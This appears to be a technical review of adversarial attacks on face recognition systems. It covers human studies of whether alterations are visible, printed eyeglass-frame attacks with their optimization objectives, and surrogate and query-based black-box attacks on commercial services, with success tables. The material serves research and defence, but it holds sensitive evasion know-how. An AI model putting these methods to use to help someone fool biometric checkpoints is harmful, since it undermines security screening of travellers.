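In the simplest human test, people see one image at a time and say whether it has been altered. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that read images and text, used 25 attacked and 25 clean images. Participants flagged 42% of the attacked images at the stronger setting, and the paper counts the other 58% as having passed the human check. That figure means little without the share of clean images that the same people flagged, because 42% would mean they were guessing, while 5% would mean they could often tell which images were attacked.

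A forced choice between two images removes some of this ambiguity, because people who lean toward answering "altered" still have to pick one of the pair. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) reports a test of this kind on recolored and retextured images, in which 598 online workers saw an original and an attacked version for three seconds and picked the realistic one. They chose the attacked version 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. The design suits altered image files better than worn objects, because a guard rarely has the unaltered face for comparison.

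Forced-choice results can mislead readers who mistake a ranking for a detection rate. In another test in *Pushing the Frontier*, participants looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and had to select the 20 that seemed most altered. The paper reports that they selected 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because every image came from an attack and participants had to select exactly half, the less conspicuous attacks were bound to score low once the set included a conspicuous one.

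In rating studies, people judge how real or how damaged a whole picture or a single object looks. For example, researchers may ask whether a pair of glasses looks like a real design. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) had people rate faces in a single room on the same 27-inch monitor. Each person judged 25 original images and 75 attacked ones on a scale from "certain that there is no artifact" to strong artifacts across the whole region. The attacks targeted face-swapping software, but the same rating method would work for attacks on face recognition. The scale measures damage to the picture, so it gives little information about whether a visible object looks natural.

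*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) is the most careful of these rating studies, though it used photographs of objects and animals instead of faces. Its 346 participants passed tests for color blindness, comprehension and attention. Each then rated 50 real and 50 attacked images from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The real photographs in the first experiment averaged only 0.92, so an attacked image with that score would have looked as real as the genuine ones, although a reader who saw only the score might think people had doubted it.

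### Guessing, prompting and sample size

When half the images in a test are attacked, a person who guesses gets 50% right on average. Suppose people correctly identify a share d of the images as attacked or clean and guess on the rest. Their expected score is d + (1 − d)/2, so a score of 60% implies that they identified only 20% without guessing. Tests with other proportions, or with a "can't tell" option, need a different baseline.

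People also see alterations that aren't there. Zhang and colleagues ran a same-or-different test in which 80% of the control pairs (32 of every 40) were identical. Participants called 70.4% of the control pairs the same, so they must have called at least 12% of the identical pairs different.

Instructions affect both kinds of error. A person told to look for digital alterations searches the skin for speckles, which few guards would do unprompted. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues began by showing participants a strongly attacked face as an example. This teaches people what to look for, but it may also lead them to expect obvious changes and miss fainter ones. Fazlija and colleagues avoided hinting at the study's purpose in their recruitment notices, but participants still knew during the test that some images were modified.

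Sample size determines how much a score near 50% can show. With n independent judgments and a true rate p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 judged images near 50%, that is ±10 percentage points, so a score of 54% is compatible with both guessing and a true rate of 64%. A margin of ±3 points requires about 1,070 judgments. In the three-second test of recolored images, each attack received at least 6,000 judgments, which gives a margin of about ±1.3 points if the judgments were independent. With that margin, people could distinguish both attacks from the originals slightly more often than chance, although the paper concludes that they had a hard time doing so.

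Judgments often aren't independent, because one person sees many images and many people see the same image. Eleven answers about one conspicuous face provide less information than one answer about each of eleven faces. A majority score is also a poor estimate of what a lone guard would notice. If each of 11 people is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, their majority is right about 75% of the time.

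Fazlija and colleagues count an attack as imperceptible only if there is evidence that real and attacked images score similarly on their scale. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a small study may have had too few participants to detect one. They instead run two tests, one to rule out that real images score more than 0.2 points higher than attacked ones, and one to rule out that they score more than 0.2 points lower. None of the six attacks they studied passed both.

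### From a cropped photograph to a person at a door

Most of these tests use still pictures on a screen. A face cropped for a recognizer lacks much of the hair, clothing and background that help people decide whether glasses or face paint look normal. The viewer may have unlimited time to study the picture, while a guard may have only a few seconds and also have to check a passport. Photograph tests could therefore overstate how often people notice an attack in real life.

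Other differences make an attack easier to notice in person than in a photograph. Someone who meets the wearer can see the thickness of a printed frame, the shine of the paper and the edge of a sticker. They may also see colors that the camera records differently, and they can ask the wearer a question. A result from photographs could therefore overstate or understate visibility, and the direction of the error probably depends on the carrier.

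Numerical measures are also difficult to use on a live wearer because they require two images that match pixel for pixel. A person who takes off the glasses between two photographs also moves their head, and for the attack in *Vision-Language Model Confidence*, even a two-pixel crop changed LPIPS more than the attack did. Researchers can avoid this by digitally adding the glasses to a single photograph, but then they are measuring the visibility of simulated glasses rather than real ones.

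A live test would send the wearer past people who don't know about the experiment, then ask them whether they noticed anything unusual. It would need a comparison with ordinary glasses or makeup, since people sometimes remark on those too. Each bystander can give only one unprompted answer, because the question alerts them, so samples are small. If none of 20 people noticed anything, the true rate of noticing could still be as high as about 14%.

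A study labeled "human evaluation" may not test whether people notice an attack. In the one in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), painters put patterns on the faces of 20 people, and the researchers measured how recognizers responded. This shows whether the attack works on real skin, but not whether people would notice the paint.

Attackers are also far rarer at a real checkpoint than in an experiment. A guard who flags 70% of attacked faces and 30% of ordinary ones would be 70% accurate in a balanced test. If one traveler in 10,000 is an attacker, the same guard would stop about 3,000 innocent people and have a 70% chance of catching the one attacker. No checkpoint could work that way, so the guard would have to ignore all but the strongest signs and would then miss many attackers whom laboratory participants would have flagged.

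## White-box perturbations and what printing, pose and cameras do to them

An attacker who can compute a recognizer's gradients can often fool it by editing an image file in ways that are hard to see. A pattern worn in front of a camera must be much stronger, which makes it visible to people. The most detailed experiments are from 2016 and 2020. Both used VGG-Face, a network that could recognize 2,622 celebrities but has since been surpassed by newer recognizers.

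### The faint pattern and the printer

Sharif and colleagues first let the attack change any pixel on the face. For each goal, dodging and impersonation, they picked 20 celebrities at random and attacked three photographs of each. Every attempt succeeded, and the average change to a pixel on the face was 1.7 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 0.93. They multiplied one of these perturbations by 20 to show it in the paper.

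They judged that such changes were probably imperceptible but would not work in front of a camera. When they printed perturbations and scanned them back in, the average error per pixel was 22.9, with a standard deviation of 38.22. Printing and scanning alone therefore changed the colors more than 13 times as much as the attack did.

That comparison makes the faint pattern look hopeless, but the averages don't settle the matter by themselves. To a first approximation, a perturbation moves the quantity that the attacker wants to minimize by

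g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + … + g_M r_M

where r_i is the change to the i-th color value and g_i is the gradient for that value. The attack chooses each r_i so that all the terms push the same way. Errors that varied independently from one value to the next would push both ways and mostly cancel. Over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image, coordinated changes have an advantage of about √150,528, or 388, over random ones of the same size. That is more than enough to make up for being 13 times smaller.

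However, printing errors are not independent. A printer can't make every color a screen can, so it replaces ranges of colors with the nearest ones it has, and ink spreads between neighboring dots. Both effects erase the small differences between adjacent pixels that make up a faint pattern. Mild smoothing may not be enough to stop the attack. Li and colleagues ran 100 perturbed images through three standard noise filters, and VGG-Face still classified every image as the attacker's target, but the test was entirely digital. A printed pattern also has to line up with a moving face, and its colors have to blend with skin whose appearance changes with the light.

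A stronger pattern can survive printing, changes in pose and the camera. If the colors on a pair of frames change the image by 100 steps, an error of 23 leaves most of the change intact. A pattern that strong is plainly visible, so the attacker needs to put it on something that people expect to see on a face.

### What each requirement does to visibility

Confining the pattern to a small area means each pixel there must change more. Suppose the sum above has to reach some value c. The smallest change that achieves this, measured by Euclidean length, is r = c·g/‖g‖². If the attacker can use only a share a of the pixels, and the gradient is about as strong there as elsewhere, each change inside that area must be 1/a times larger. For frames that cover 6.5% of the image, that is about 15 times larger, which would turn an average change of 1.7 into 26. The estimate is rough, because recognizers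 don't respond linearly to changes of that size and the area around the eyes matters more than most. In a digital example from Li and colleagues, restricting changes to the left half of a photograph, or to its top left quarter, sharply increased the noise needed to reach the same target and made the pattern easy to see.

For the frames that people actually wore, Sharif and colleagues minimized

Σ_{x∈X} loss(f(x + r), t) + κ₁·TV(r) + κ₂·NPS(r)

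The loss is low when the recognizer f gives the target identity t a high probability, and X is a set of photographs of the wearer. TV is total variation, the measure of roughness, NPS is a "non-printability score", and κ₁ and κ₂ weight these last two terms. This formulation omits the basic one's κ|r| term, which kept the whole change small. Nothing in the search therefore makes the pattern faint, and the attacker relies entirely on the glasses to make it acceptable.

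Adding up the loss over many photographs favors a pattern that works in most of them over one that works perfectly in a single picture. The researchers also moved and tilted the frames slightly during the search, since glasses shift on the nose. Fine detail that helps only in one exact position then gains little, which favors broad patches of color. Penalizing roughness also favors broad, smooth patches. These look more like a design than speckles do, but the penalty rules out some effective patterns, and the attacker may need stronger colors or a larger area to compensate.

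The score for printability is, for each pixel,

NPS(p̂) = Π_{p∈P} |p̂ − p|

where p̂ is the pixel's color and P is a set of colors that the printer can reproduce, which the researchers cut down to 30. The product is zero if p̂ is one of these colors and grows as p̂ moves away from all of them. This discourages the most vivid colors, so the frames may come out slightly less garish. The attack has fewer colors to work with, though.

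In *On adversarial patches*, Pautov, Melnikov and colleagues (2019) attacked a version of ArcFace, then one of the best public face recognizers. They printed their patterns in shades of gray because printing and photography distorted colors so much. Gray eyeglass frames seem easier to pass off as ordinary than multicolored ones. But the size of the frames was crucial, and they settled on a pair 16.5 cm wide and 6.4 cm high, which is large for adult glasses.

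### Three people in printed frames

Sharif and colleagues photographed three of themselves in a room without outside windows, taking 30 to 50 images per session. The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly. The two recognizers reused most of VGG-Face, with a new final stage trained on 10 people in one and 143 in the other.

| Wearer | People known to the recognizer | Images that dodged | Impersonation target | Images taken for the target | Same, with a threshold |
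|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| B | 10 | 97.22% | Wearer C | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| C, larger frames | 10 | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| A | 143 | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| B | 143 | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| C | 143 | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The attack chose the colors of the glasses frames with full knowledge of the smaller recognizer's parameters, but Wearer C still needed larger, more visible frames to fool it. In the standard frames, which covered about 6% of the image, he was recognized every time. He needed frames covering 10% for both impersonation and dodging. He was the only person in the network's training set who wore glasses, and the researchers suspected that it had come to associate glasses with him.

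The percentages look more precise than they are. All the images in a session show one person wearing one pattern, so the table covers six dodging patterns and six impersonation patterns, all under similar conditions. The researchers acknowledged that the attacks would be harder to carry out against a street camera, where light and distance change.

For dodging, the study also doesn't report how well the recognizers identified people wearing the same frames in a plain color, though they identified all three people correctly without glasses. Some of the dodging could have come from covering part of the face, especially since randomly colored glasses sometimes fooled the commercial service Face++ straight away. The missing comparison matters less for impersonation, because plain frames are unlikely to make someone pass for John Malkovich in every image. Leonenkova and colleagues did include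 a similar comparison in their 2026 test with a phone screen. They report, without giving figures, that the camera still identified the person correctly when the screen was black, white or randomly patterned.

### How much noise an impersonation needs

Li and colleagues worked only with image files, but they tested far more pairs of people. They attacked VGG-Face with full knowledge of the network and measured the noise by RMSE. They set the limit for visible noise at an RMSE of 2 by looking at one face at increasing levels of noise, without asking anyone else to judge it.

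The noise needed varied widely with the target. The novelist Michael Crichton's photograph needed a noise level of 0.88 to pass for the actor A.J. Buckley, 1.65 for the comedian Adam Buxton and 2.26 for the actor Boris Kodjoe. The researchers also drew 100 people at random, had each impersonate the others, and repeated this ten times with new draws. The impersonations succeeded 39.9% of the time with noise capped at 2, but only 10.4% of the time with a cap of 1.5. The success rate of an "imperceptible" attack therefore depends heavily on the noise cap, which the researchers chose by eye.

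Success varied as much by attacker as by target. At a noise level of up to 2, the actress Abbie Cornish could impersonate 58% of the other people in the dataset, the actor Aaron Yoo 17.7%, and the composer A.R. Rahman 6.5%. The researchers suggested that this might be because most people in the dataset were white.

They then sorted some of the people by apparent skin color, gender and age, keeping only those whose labels they all agreed on. The attackers in every test were young white men. At a noise level of up to 1.5, they could impersonate other young white men in 25.65% of cases, compared with 10.4% for random pairs. At up to 2, they succeeded in about 40% of cases when the target was a woman or an older man, and in 31.85% when the target was a young Black man. Li and colleagues concluded that VGG-Face relied more on color than on shape or texture. That could explain the gap, but so could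 a training set with few Black faces. Because the test included no Black attackers, it can't show how visible a Black man's attack on a white target would have to be.

The effect of similarity was less clear when people wore frames. Wearer A, a 41-year-old white man, passed for Milla Jovovich in most images, while wearer C rarely passed for Clive Owen. The smaller recognizer chose among only ten people, so there were few other identities it could return instead of the target.

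Sharif and colleagues reported that every whole-face impersonation of VGG-Face succeeded, while Li and colleagues reported that 39.9% did, mostly because only Li and colleagues capped the noise. They counted any impersonation that needed more than 2 as a failure, whereas Sharif and colleagues let the attack use as much noise as it needed and reported the average. Both agreed that an attacker with no limit on noise could always reach the target.

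The noise figures are harder to compare. If 1.7 is the average change to a color value and 0.93 is the spread across values, the RMSE on the face would be √(1.7² + 0.93²), or about 1.94. An average so close to 2 would mean that many attempts exceeded 2, which fits the later result. But Sharif and colleagues added up the changes to all three color channels in their face detection experiment. They don't specify whether they did so here, but if they did, the change per channel was only about a third as large. Their average also includes dodging, which usually needs less noise than impersonation.

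### One pattern for several photographs

A person looks slightly different in every image, so an attacker needs a pattern that works in more than one. Li and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would make VGG-Face identify the attacker as the target in two or three different photographs. With noise capped at 2, the success rate fell from 39.9% for one photograph to 2.28% for two and 0.6% for three. In one example with Michael Crichton, the noise level rose from 1.75 for one photograph to 3.60 for two and 7.89 for three.

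Needing to succeed in two photographs explains only part of this fall. If the two were independent attempts, each with a 39.9% chance of success, both would succeed about 16% of the time. The actual rate was a seventh of that, so most of the fall came from having to use the same pattern in both.

The 2016 frames had to work in about 30 photographs, and several did so almost perfectly. This is probably because their colors could be as strong as the printer allowed and the photographs were all taken in one session in one room. Li and colleagues instead used celebrity pictures taken on different occasions, with different lighting and angles. A passport gate, where people stand still under fixed lighting, is closer to the 2016 conditions, while a street camera is closer to those in the celebrity pictures.

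Simulations on later networks also suggest that strong, visible patterns are easier to reuse. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, attacked five recognizers, three of them versions of ArcFace, with full knowledge of each. They tested how often one pattern could hide several people at once. Like hiding one person in several poses, this requires a pattern that doesn't depend on a single image. The table gives the range of dodging rates across the five networks.

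| Type of change | One face | Five faces | Twenty faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise, at most 8 per color value | 94–100% | 80–100% | 3–21% |
| Eyeglass frames | 98–100% | 71–100% | 2–62% |
| Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 91–100% | 15–100% | 0–61% |
| Face mask | 99–100% | 92–100% | 56–91% |

The mask did best even though its pattern was only a 16-by-8 grid of colors, kept coarse because cloth can't hold fine detail. The stickers covered about 20% of the image but still did worse than the frames on all five networks when twenty faces shared a pattern, though only barely on one, so area was not the only factor. Tong and colleagues had put the stickers on parts of the face that matter less for recognition. Nobody wore any of these patterns, and the researchers treated the simulations as a worst case for the defender because a real attacker has to satisfy more constraints. The paper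 gives identical figures for shared masks on two of the networks, which may be a copying error.

For dodging, one digital pattern can work on many photographs of the same person. *OPOM* (2022) introduced such masks, which people can add to their pictures before posting them online. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) computes a mask from one photograph and a few synthetic ones made from it. In one set of tests on six recognizers, this mask kept the person's own pictures from being the best match 85.4% of the time on average, compared with 74.2% for the best version of *OPOM*. Neither attack used the target recognizer's internals. Both rates are far higher than the 2.28% for impersonation, but dodging is usually the easier goal, and Yahn and colleagues allow stronger changes around the eyes, nose and mouth and in finely textured areas,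 where noise is harder to see. Their masks exist only in image files, so they don't show that a person could wear something equally faint.

Pautov and colleagues provide a rare chance to separate the effect of pose from that of printing. They measured the cosine similarity of the attacked face to the wearer and to the target in three kinds of photograph. For the eyeglass frames, the similarity to the wearer before the attack was between 0.65 and 0.70, and the similarity to the target was below 0.30.

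| Photographs | Similarity to wearer | Similarity to target | Target's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to compute the pattern | 0.041 | 0.648 | 0.607 |
| New photographs, pattern added digitally | 0.317 | 0.451 | 0.134 |
| New photographs, pattern printed and worn | 0.305 | 0.363 | 0.058 |

Most of the target's lead disappeared in new photographs, before the researchers printed anything. Printing and wearing the frames then cut the remaining lead by more than half. The final lead of 0.058 could be partly chance, because the second row has only three photographs and the third has five. A forehead sticker ended up with a similar lead of 0.068. A nose sticker did not work on a real face, even when the researchers enlarged it.

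The attack generally worked better when the pattern was larger or closer to the eyes, where observers are most likely to notice it. The computed patterns tended to resemble sketches of facial features, which the researchers found interesting, but they did not ask people how the patterns looked.

### Newer recognizers

Newer networks have not made faint digital attacks harder. In *RobFR*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020) searched for the smallest changes that would make 15 recognizers, including several versions of ArcFace, wrongly reject a matching pair of photographs (dodging) or accept a non-matching pair (impersonation). With the most effective white-box attack, the median RMSE needed was between 0.54 and 0.85 for dodging and between 0.39 and 0.71 for impersonation. For the public ArcFace model, it was 0.79 for dodging and 0.64 for impersonation. Changing 41% of the color values by a single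 step and leaving the rest alone produces an RMSE of 0.64.

All of these medians are well below 2, but the task was easier than naming one person among 2,622. To impersonate someone, the attacked photograph only had to be similar enough to one picture of the target, and the thresholds were lenient (a cosine similarity of about 0.28 for the ArcFace model). The lenient thresholds probably explain why impersonation took smaller changes than dodging on 14 of the 15 networks, the reverse of the usual order. At a threshold of 0.28, the wearer of the gray frames would have matched both himself and his target, although that study used a different ArcFace model.

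A defender can force the attacker to use more visible noise, but the recognizer becomes less accurate. When Yang and colleagues trained recognizers on attacked images, the median RMSE needed to fool them rose to between 1.43 and 2.51, around the level that Li and colleagues considered visible. The defended networks judged only 85% to 91.3% of ordinary pairs correctly, while each of the 15 undefended ones scored at least 98.2%. Few passport-gate operators would accept that many errors to stop a digital attack that requires access to the image file.

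Neither of these later benchmarks tested whether a pattern survives on a real face. Physical attacks on newer recognizers have mostly dealt with the camera by simulating it better or by using more of the face. According to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues, the PadvFace attack accounts for color errors, sticker bending and lighting changes in its search, and other researchers turned to larger patches and stickers because eyeglasses cover a small area. Better simulation could in principle allow a fainter pattern, since less of its strength would go toward conditions that never occur, but a larger patch makes the attack more visible.

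All the white-box results also assume that the attacker computes the pattern on the same network that the camera uses. Li and colleagues tested whether attacks carry over to a different network by taking 10,000 images that had fooled VGG-Face and running them through AlexNet, an older and simpler network that they had adapted to the same celebrities. AlexNet misidentified most of the images, but never as the intended target. If its errors had been spread evenly over the other identities, about four images would have matched their target by chance. The high error rate is weak evidence that dodging carries over, because the paper does not report AlexNet's error rate on the unaltered photographs. The researchers suggested checking each face with two different networks as a defense, but did not test this against an attacker who knew both networks and could compute a pattern for the two together.

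## Attacking without the internals: surrogate models, queries and their cost in visibility

Few attackers know the parameters of the recognizer at a passport gate. Without them, an attacker can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope that it transfers to the target, or search for one by querying the target. Both methods guide the attacker less accurately than the target's gradient would, so the attacker usually has to change the image more.

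### Why a less accurate direction needs a larger change

Suppose a recognizer's score is a simple weighted sum of the color values, s(x) = w·x + b, and the attacker has to raise it by m. The gradient of this score is w. A change r raises the score by

w·r = c‖w‖‖r‖

where c is the cosine of the angle between r and w. The score rises by m when

‖r‖ = m/(c‖w‖)

A white-box attacker knows w and can make c equal to 1, so a change of size m/‖w‖ is enough. At c = 0.5 the change must be twice as large, and at c = 0.1 ten times as large.

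For an attacker with a surrogate, c measures how well the surrogate's gradient agrees with the target's. For an attacker who queries the target, c depends on the number of queries. If each query reveals how steeply the score rises along one random direction, then after q queries about a region with d color values, the attacker knows the part of the gradient that lies in the span of those q directions. On average, this part accounts for q/d of the gradient's squared length, so the best direction the attacker can construct from it has a cosine of about √(q/d) with the gradient.

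*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved the corresponding result for linear classifiers. If the attacker may only search a random q-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, the smallest successful change is about √(d/q) times the smallest one in the full space. When q is at least 250, this estimate is usually accurate to within about 15%.

The eyeglass frames of 2016 covered about 9,800 color values, which gives the following sizes.

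| Queries | Cosine c | Size of change, compared with white-box |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 9.9 times |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 3.1 times |
| 5,000 | 0.71 | 1.4 times |
| 9,800 | 1 | The same |

On worn frames, a larger perturbation requires stronger colors or a larger area. The rough estimate for white-box frames was an average change of 26 on the scale of 0 to 255. Three times that is 78, which a printer can reproduce. An attacker with only 100 queries would need ten times that estimate, or 260, which exceeds the scale, so the frames would have to be bigger.

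Real recognizers aren't linear, and the estimate can be wrong in both directions. Fawzi and colleagues extended their result to classifiers with curved boundaries, but only if the curvature is small, and this condition becomes stricter as the attacker searches fewer directions. The gradient of a nonlinear recognizer also changes as the image changes, so the attacker has to keep measuring it. However, the attacker can search smooth patterns instead of random ones. A smooth pattern has far fewer values to find than a speckled one, and if the recognizer responds strongly to smooth patterns, c will be higher than √(q/d). The formula also uses Euclidean length as its measure of size, which is a poor guide to what people notice.

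### Computing the perturbation on a surrogate

Yang and colleagues found that the parts of the face that mattered most differed between recognizers, and thought this was why perturbations often failed to transfer. Perturbations transferred well between recognizers from the same family of architectures. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that detect faked images. Across 3,540 pairings of 60 detectors, perturbations transferred more often when the surrogate and the target had the same underlying network or training data. A detector that seemed robust to attacks built on one surrogate could still be vulnerable to attacks built on another. An attacker who correctly guesses which public model a company started from may therefore need a much smaller change than one who guesses badly.

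*Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) helps show how much larger the change has to be. It studied perturbations that people add to their photographs before posting them, to avoid face recognition. The researchers computed each perturbation on three recognizers with MI-FGSM, a standard gradient method, and tested it on a fourth. The table shows the average success rate for 300 photographs as the maximum change to any color value increased. In the first results column, software shrank the whole photograph to the recognizer's input size, as many papers on these perturbations do. In the second, it found, aligned and cropped the face first, as deployed systems do.

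| Largest change allowed (0–255 scale) | Success, whole photograph | Success, aligned face |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.2% | 0.5% |
| 12 | 25.2% | 14.2% |
| 16 | 59.6% | 37.4% |
| 21 | 84.5% | 64.4% |
| 26 | 93.2% | 82.5% |
| 32 | 96.3% | 91.1% |

On aligned faces, the surrogate attack would need a limit of about 18 to succeed half the time. With full knowledge of the recognizer, Yang and colleagues reached the same success rate with limits of 1.06 to 1.78 across 15 recognizers. The surrogate attack's limit is at least ten times larger, which in the linear picture corresponds to a cosine of 0.1 or less.

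This comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Parlayıcı and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the altered photograph no longer matched its own original, which is harder than keeping it from matching another photograph of the same person. They also computed the perturbations for whole photographs, so part of the loss on aligned faces came from the mismatch in input.

That loss can be large. In a separate run with 1,000 photographs and a limit of 16, success fell from 54.8% to 24.4% when the same altered files went through face detection and alignment. When the researchers included alignment in the computation, success on aligned faces rose to 74.6%. A black-box attacker therefore has to guess both how the system prepares the image and how the network works.

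The original perturbations depended on the exact positions at which the software sampled the photograph. Shifting those positions by half a pixel of the recognizer's input reduced their success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. Someone walking past a camera can't control the position of their face that precisely, so a worn pattern can't depend on such fine detail.

Parlayıcı and colleagues nearly eliminated the loss from the half-pixel shift by making the pattern smoother, but success on whole photographs fell from 60.1% to 41.3%. Concentrating the smooth pattern on the face raised success to 91.8% and kept the average change the same, but doubled the strongest change from 16 to 32. Smoothness may make a pattern easier to overlook, while a stronger change in the middle of the face probably makes it more noticeable. The success rates don't show which effect is larger.

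Impersonation is harder to transfer than dodging, as Yang and colleagues also found, because the perturbation has to bring the image close to an unknown recognizer's representation of one particular person. When Li and colleagues tried VGG-Face impersonations on AlexNet, all of them failed.

Some attacks that researchers test under the black-box label don't need a surrogate. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for defenders in which a public ArcFace model served as the attacker's surrogate. The final test used four kinds of attack. Two were gradient methods, but the third drew a grid of black lines over the image, and the fourth altered the most significant bits of pixel values, which left visible artifacts. A defender's score on such a test is weak evidence of how well the defense handles attacks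 that people would miss.

### Replacing the gradient with queries

With enough queries, an attacker can make up for most of what they don't know about a recognizer. In *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) attacked three recognizers that answered only "match" or "no match", without a score from which to estimate a gradient.

The attack starts with an image that already fools the recognizer but looks nothing like the attacker's photograph. This image is random noise for dodging and a photograph of the target for impersonation. The attack moves it toward the attacker's photograph in small random steps, keeping only those that still fool the recognizer, and uses past steps to estimate which parts of the image are worth changing. To save queries, it searches over a coarse grid of 6,075 values and enlarges the result to the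 full image's 37,632 values. Each successful step makes the alteration less visible, so an attacker who runs out of queries early is left with a conspicuous image.

The table shows the results for dodging ArcFace, averaged over 500 pairs of photographs. The third column compares them with the white-box RMSE of 0.79 that Yang and colleagues found for an ArcFace model, and the last column gives the estimate √(d/q) for the full image.

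| Queries | RMSE (0–255 scale) | Multiple of white-box result | Multiple from the linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13.5 | 17 | 6.1 |
| 5,000 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1 |

With 1,000 queries the change was nearly three times as large as the linear estimate, probably because a yes-or-no answer carries much less information than a score. By 10,000 queries it had fallen below 2, the level at which Li and colleagues thought noise on a face became easy to see. The multiples are approximate because the two studies used different pairs and thresholds, and one reports averages and the other medians.

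The search method mattered as much as the number of queries. After 10,000 queries, two older attacks still had RMSEs of 9.9 and 13.0, compared with 1.8 for the new one. So a black-box perturbation may be conspicuous because the attacker used a poor search method, and a better method could hide it without more knowledge of the recognizer.

Dong and colleagues judged from examples that 2,000 queries were enough to make the changes visually indistinguishable. They did not test this on observers.

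Tencent's commercial face comparison service was harder to fool than ArcFace. The researchers tried ten impersonations on it, with up to 10,000 queries each. The RMSE was about 12.9, eight times the RMSE for impersonation on ArcFace with the same number of queries. They counted only similarity scores above 90 as a match. Yang and colleagues later found that a threshold of about 51 worked best for a Tencent service, so the strict threshold may explain part of the difference.

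### What people noticed

The clearest evidence on whether people can see these changes comes from a 2021 study by Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues. They attacked the recognizer InceptionResnetV1 using 500 pairs of photographs from LFW, a public collection of faces. Both photographs in a pair showed the same person, and the attack altered one until the recognizer no longer matched it to the other. The attacker could see the distance between the two photographs' embeddings but not the network's internals, and in most tests could send up to 10,000 queries.

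The researchers then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a mix of unaltered faces and faces altered in successful attacks. Each survey contained ten faces, and 11 workers marked each one as altered, not altered or "can't tell". The "human accuracy" was the share of images for which the majority answer was correct, out of 100 images across ten surveys.

One of the four attacks, NES, estimates the gradient by trying small random changes and measuring how the distance changes. Raising the limit on perturbation size from 10 to 50 cut the mean number of queries from 5,287 to 905, while human accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.82. In this version of NES, the size of each step is proportional to the limit, so a higher limit lets the attack reach its goal in fewer steps but leaves a stronger pattern.

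The two ends of that range differ in success as well as visibility, because at a limit of 10 the attack succeeded on only 76% of pairs. A fairer comparison starts at a limit of 20, where it succeeded on 99.8%. As the limit rose from 20 to 50, the mean number of queries fell from 2,302 to 905 and human accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.82. With 100 images at each setting, so large a rise in accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. An attacker who wants to send fewer queries has to accept a more visible change, at least with this method.

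At a limit of 20, all four attacks almost always succeeded, but people noticed one of them far more often than the others.

| Attack | Success rate | Human accuracy | Average size (L2) | Average DSSIM | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 97.8% | 0.59 | 4.78 | 0.016 | 4,286 |
| NES | 99.8% | 0.60 | 5.92 | 0.025 | 2,302 |
| Bandits | 99.8% | 0.54 | 6.75 | 0.033 | 1,674 |
| Square | 99.8% | 0.97 | 14.97 | 0.059 | 1,121 |

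Square was the quickest attack and by far the most visible. It uses the whole allowance for every image, while the others stop as soon as the recognizer fails. Bandits needed only about 550 more queries than Square, yet people were barely better than chance at judging its images.

The L2 norm and DSSIM rise in the same order down the table, and the researchers found an almost linear relation between them across all settings, so reporting both adds little to reporting one. Human accuracy doesn't follow that order, although the gaps between the first three attacks are small enough to be chance. The earlier comparison of two attacks with equal DSSIM also suggests that human accuracy doesn't follow DSSIM.

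Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues concluded that no attack both succeeded every time and escaped human detection. Their results don't show how much of the visibility came from not knowing the model's internals, because they had no white-box attack for comparison. All the changes were digital and covered the face with a pattern nobody could wear. The workers noticed more of the attacks on brightly lit faces with a lot of visible skin, which suggests that visibility also depends on the setting.

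### Glasses for a commercial system

An attacker who puts the pattern on glasses may not need many queries. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues attacked the commercial service Face++ after training it to recognize the same ten people as their smaller white-box recognizer. Face++ returned its three best candidates with confidence scores. The researchers confined the pattern to the same kind of eyeglass frames as before and tried to impersonate a chosen person.

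They used particle swarm optimization, which tests a group of candidate solutions and moves each one toward the best found so far. Here the group consisted of 25 pairs of glasses with randomly chosen, smoothly varying colors. For each pair, the attack calculated

rank of the target × (top score / target's score)

This equals 1 when the service ranks the target first, and is higher otherwise. If the target isn't among the three candidates, the service gives no information about how close the glasses have come. The attacker then tries to impersonate someone on the list, hoping this will bring the real target into the top three.

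The researchers chose two pairs of people at random and two in which the target was not among the first three candidates. They ran each attack three times, and every run succeeded.

| Attacker | Target | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| A 33-year-old woman | Wearer C | 25 |
| The same woman | Clive Owen | 59 |
| Clive Owen | Wearer A | 109 |
| Drew Barrymore | Wearer B | 134 |

The average of 25 queries in the first row equals one test of each of the 25 starting pairs, so random glasses were probably enough for that impersonation without further search.

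By the linear estimate, 100 queries over 9,800 color values would require a change ten times as large as a white-box one. But the change did not have to be small, because the search could use strong colors anywhere on the frames. There were also only ten identities, and every answer listed three of them. Against a service with thousands of enrolled people, a given target would rarely appear in the top three, so the search would often have no information to guide it.

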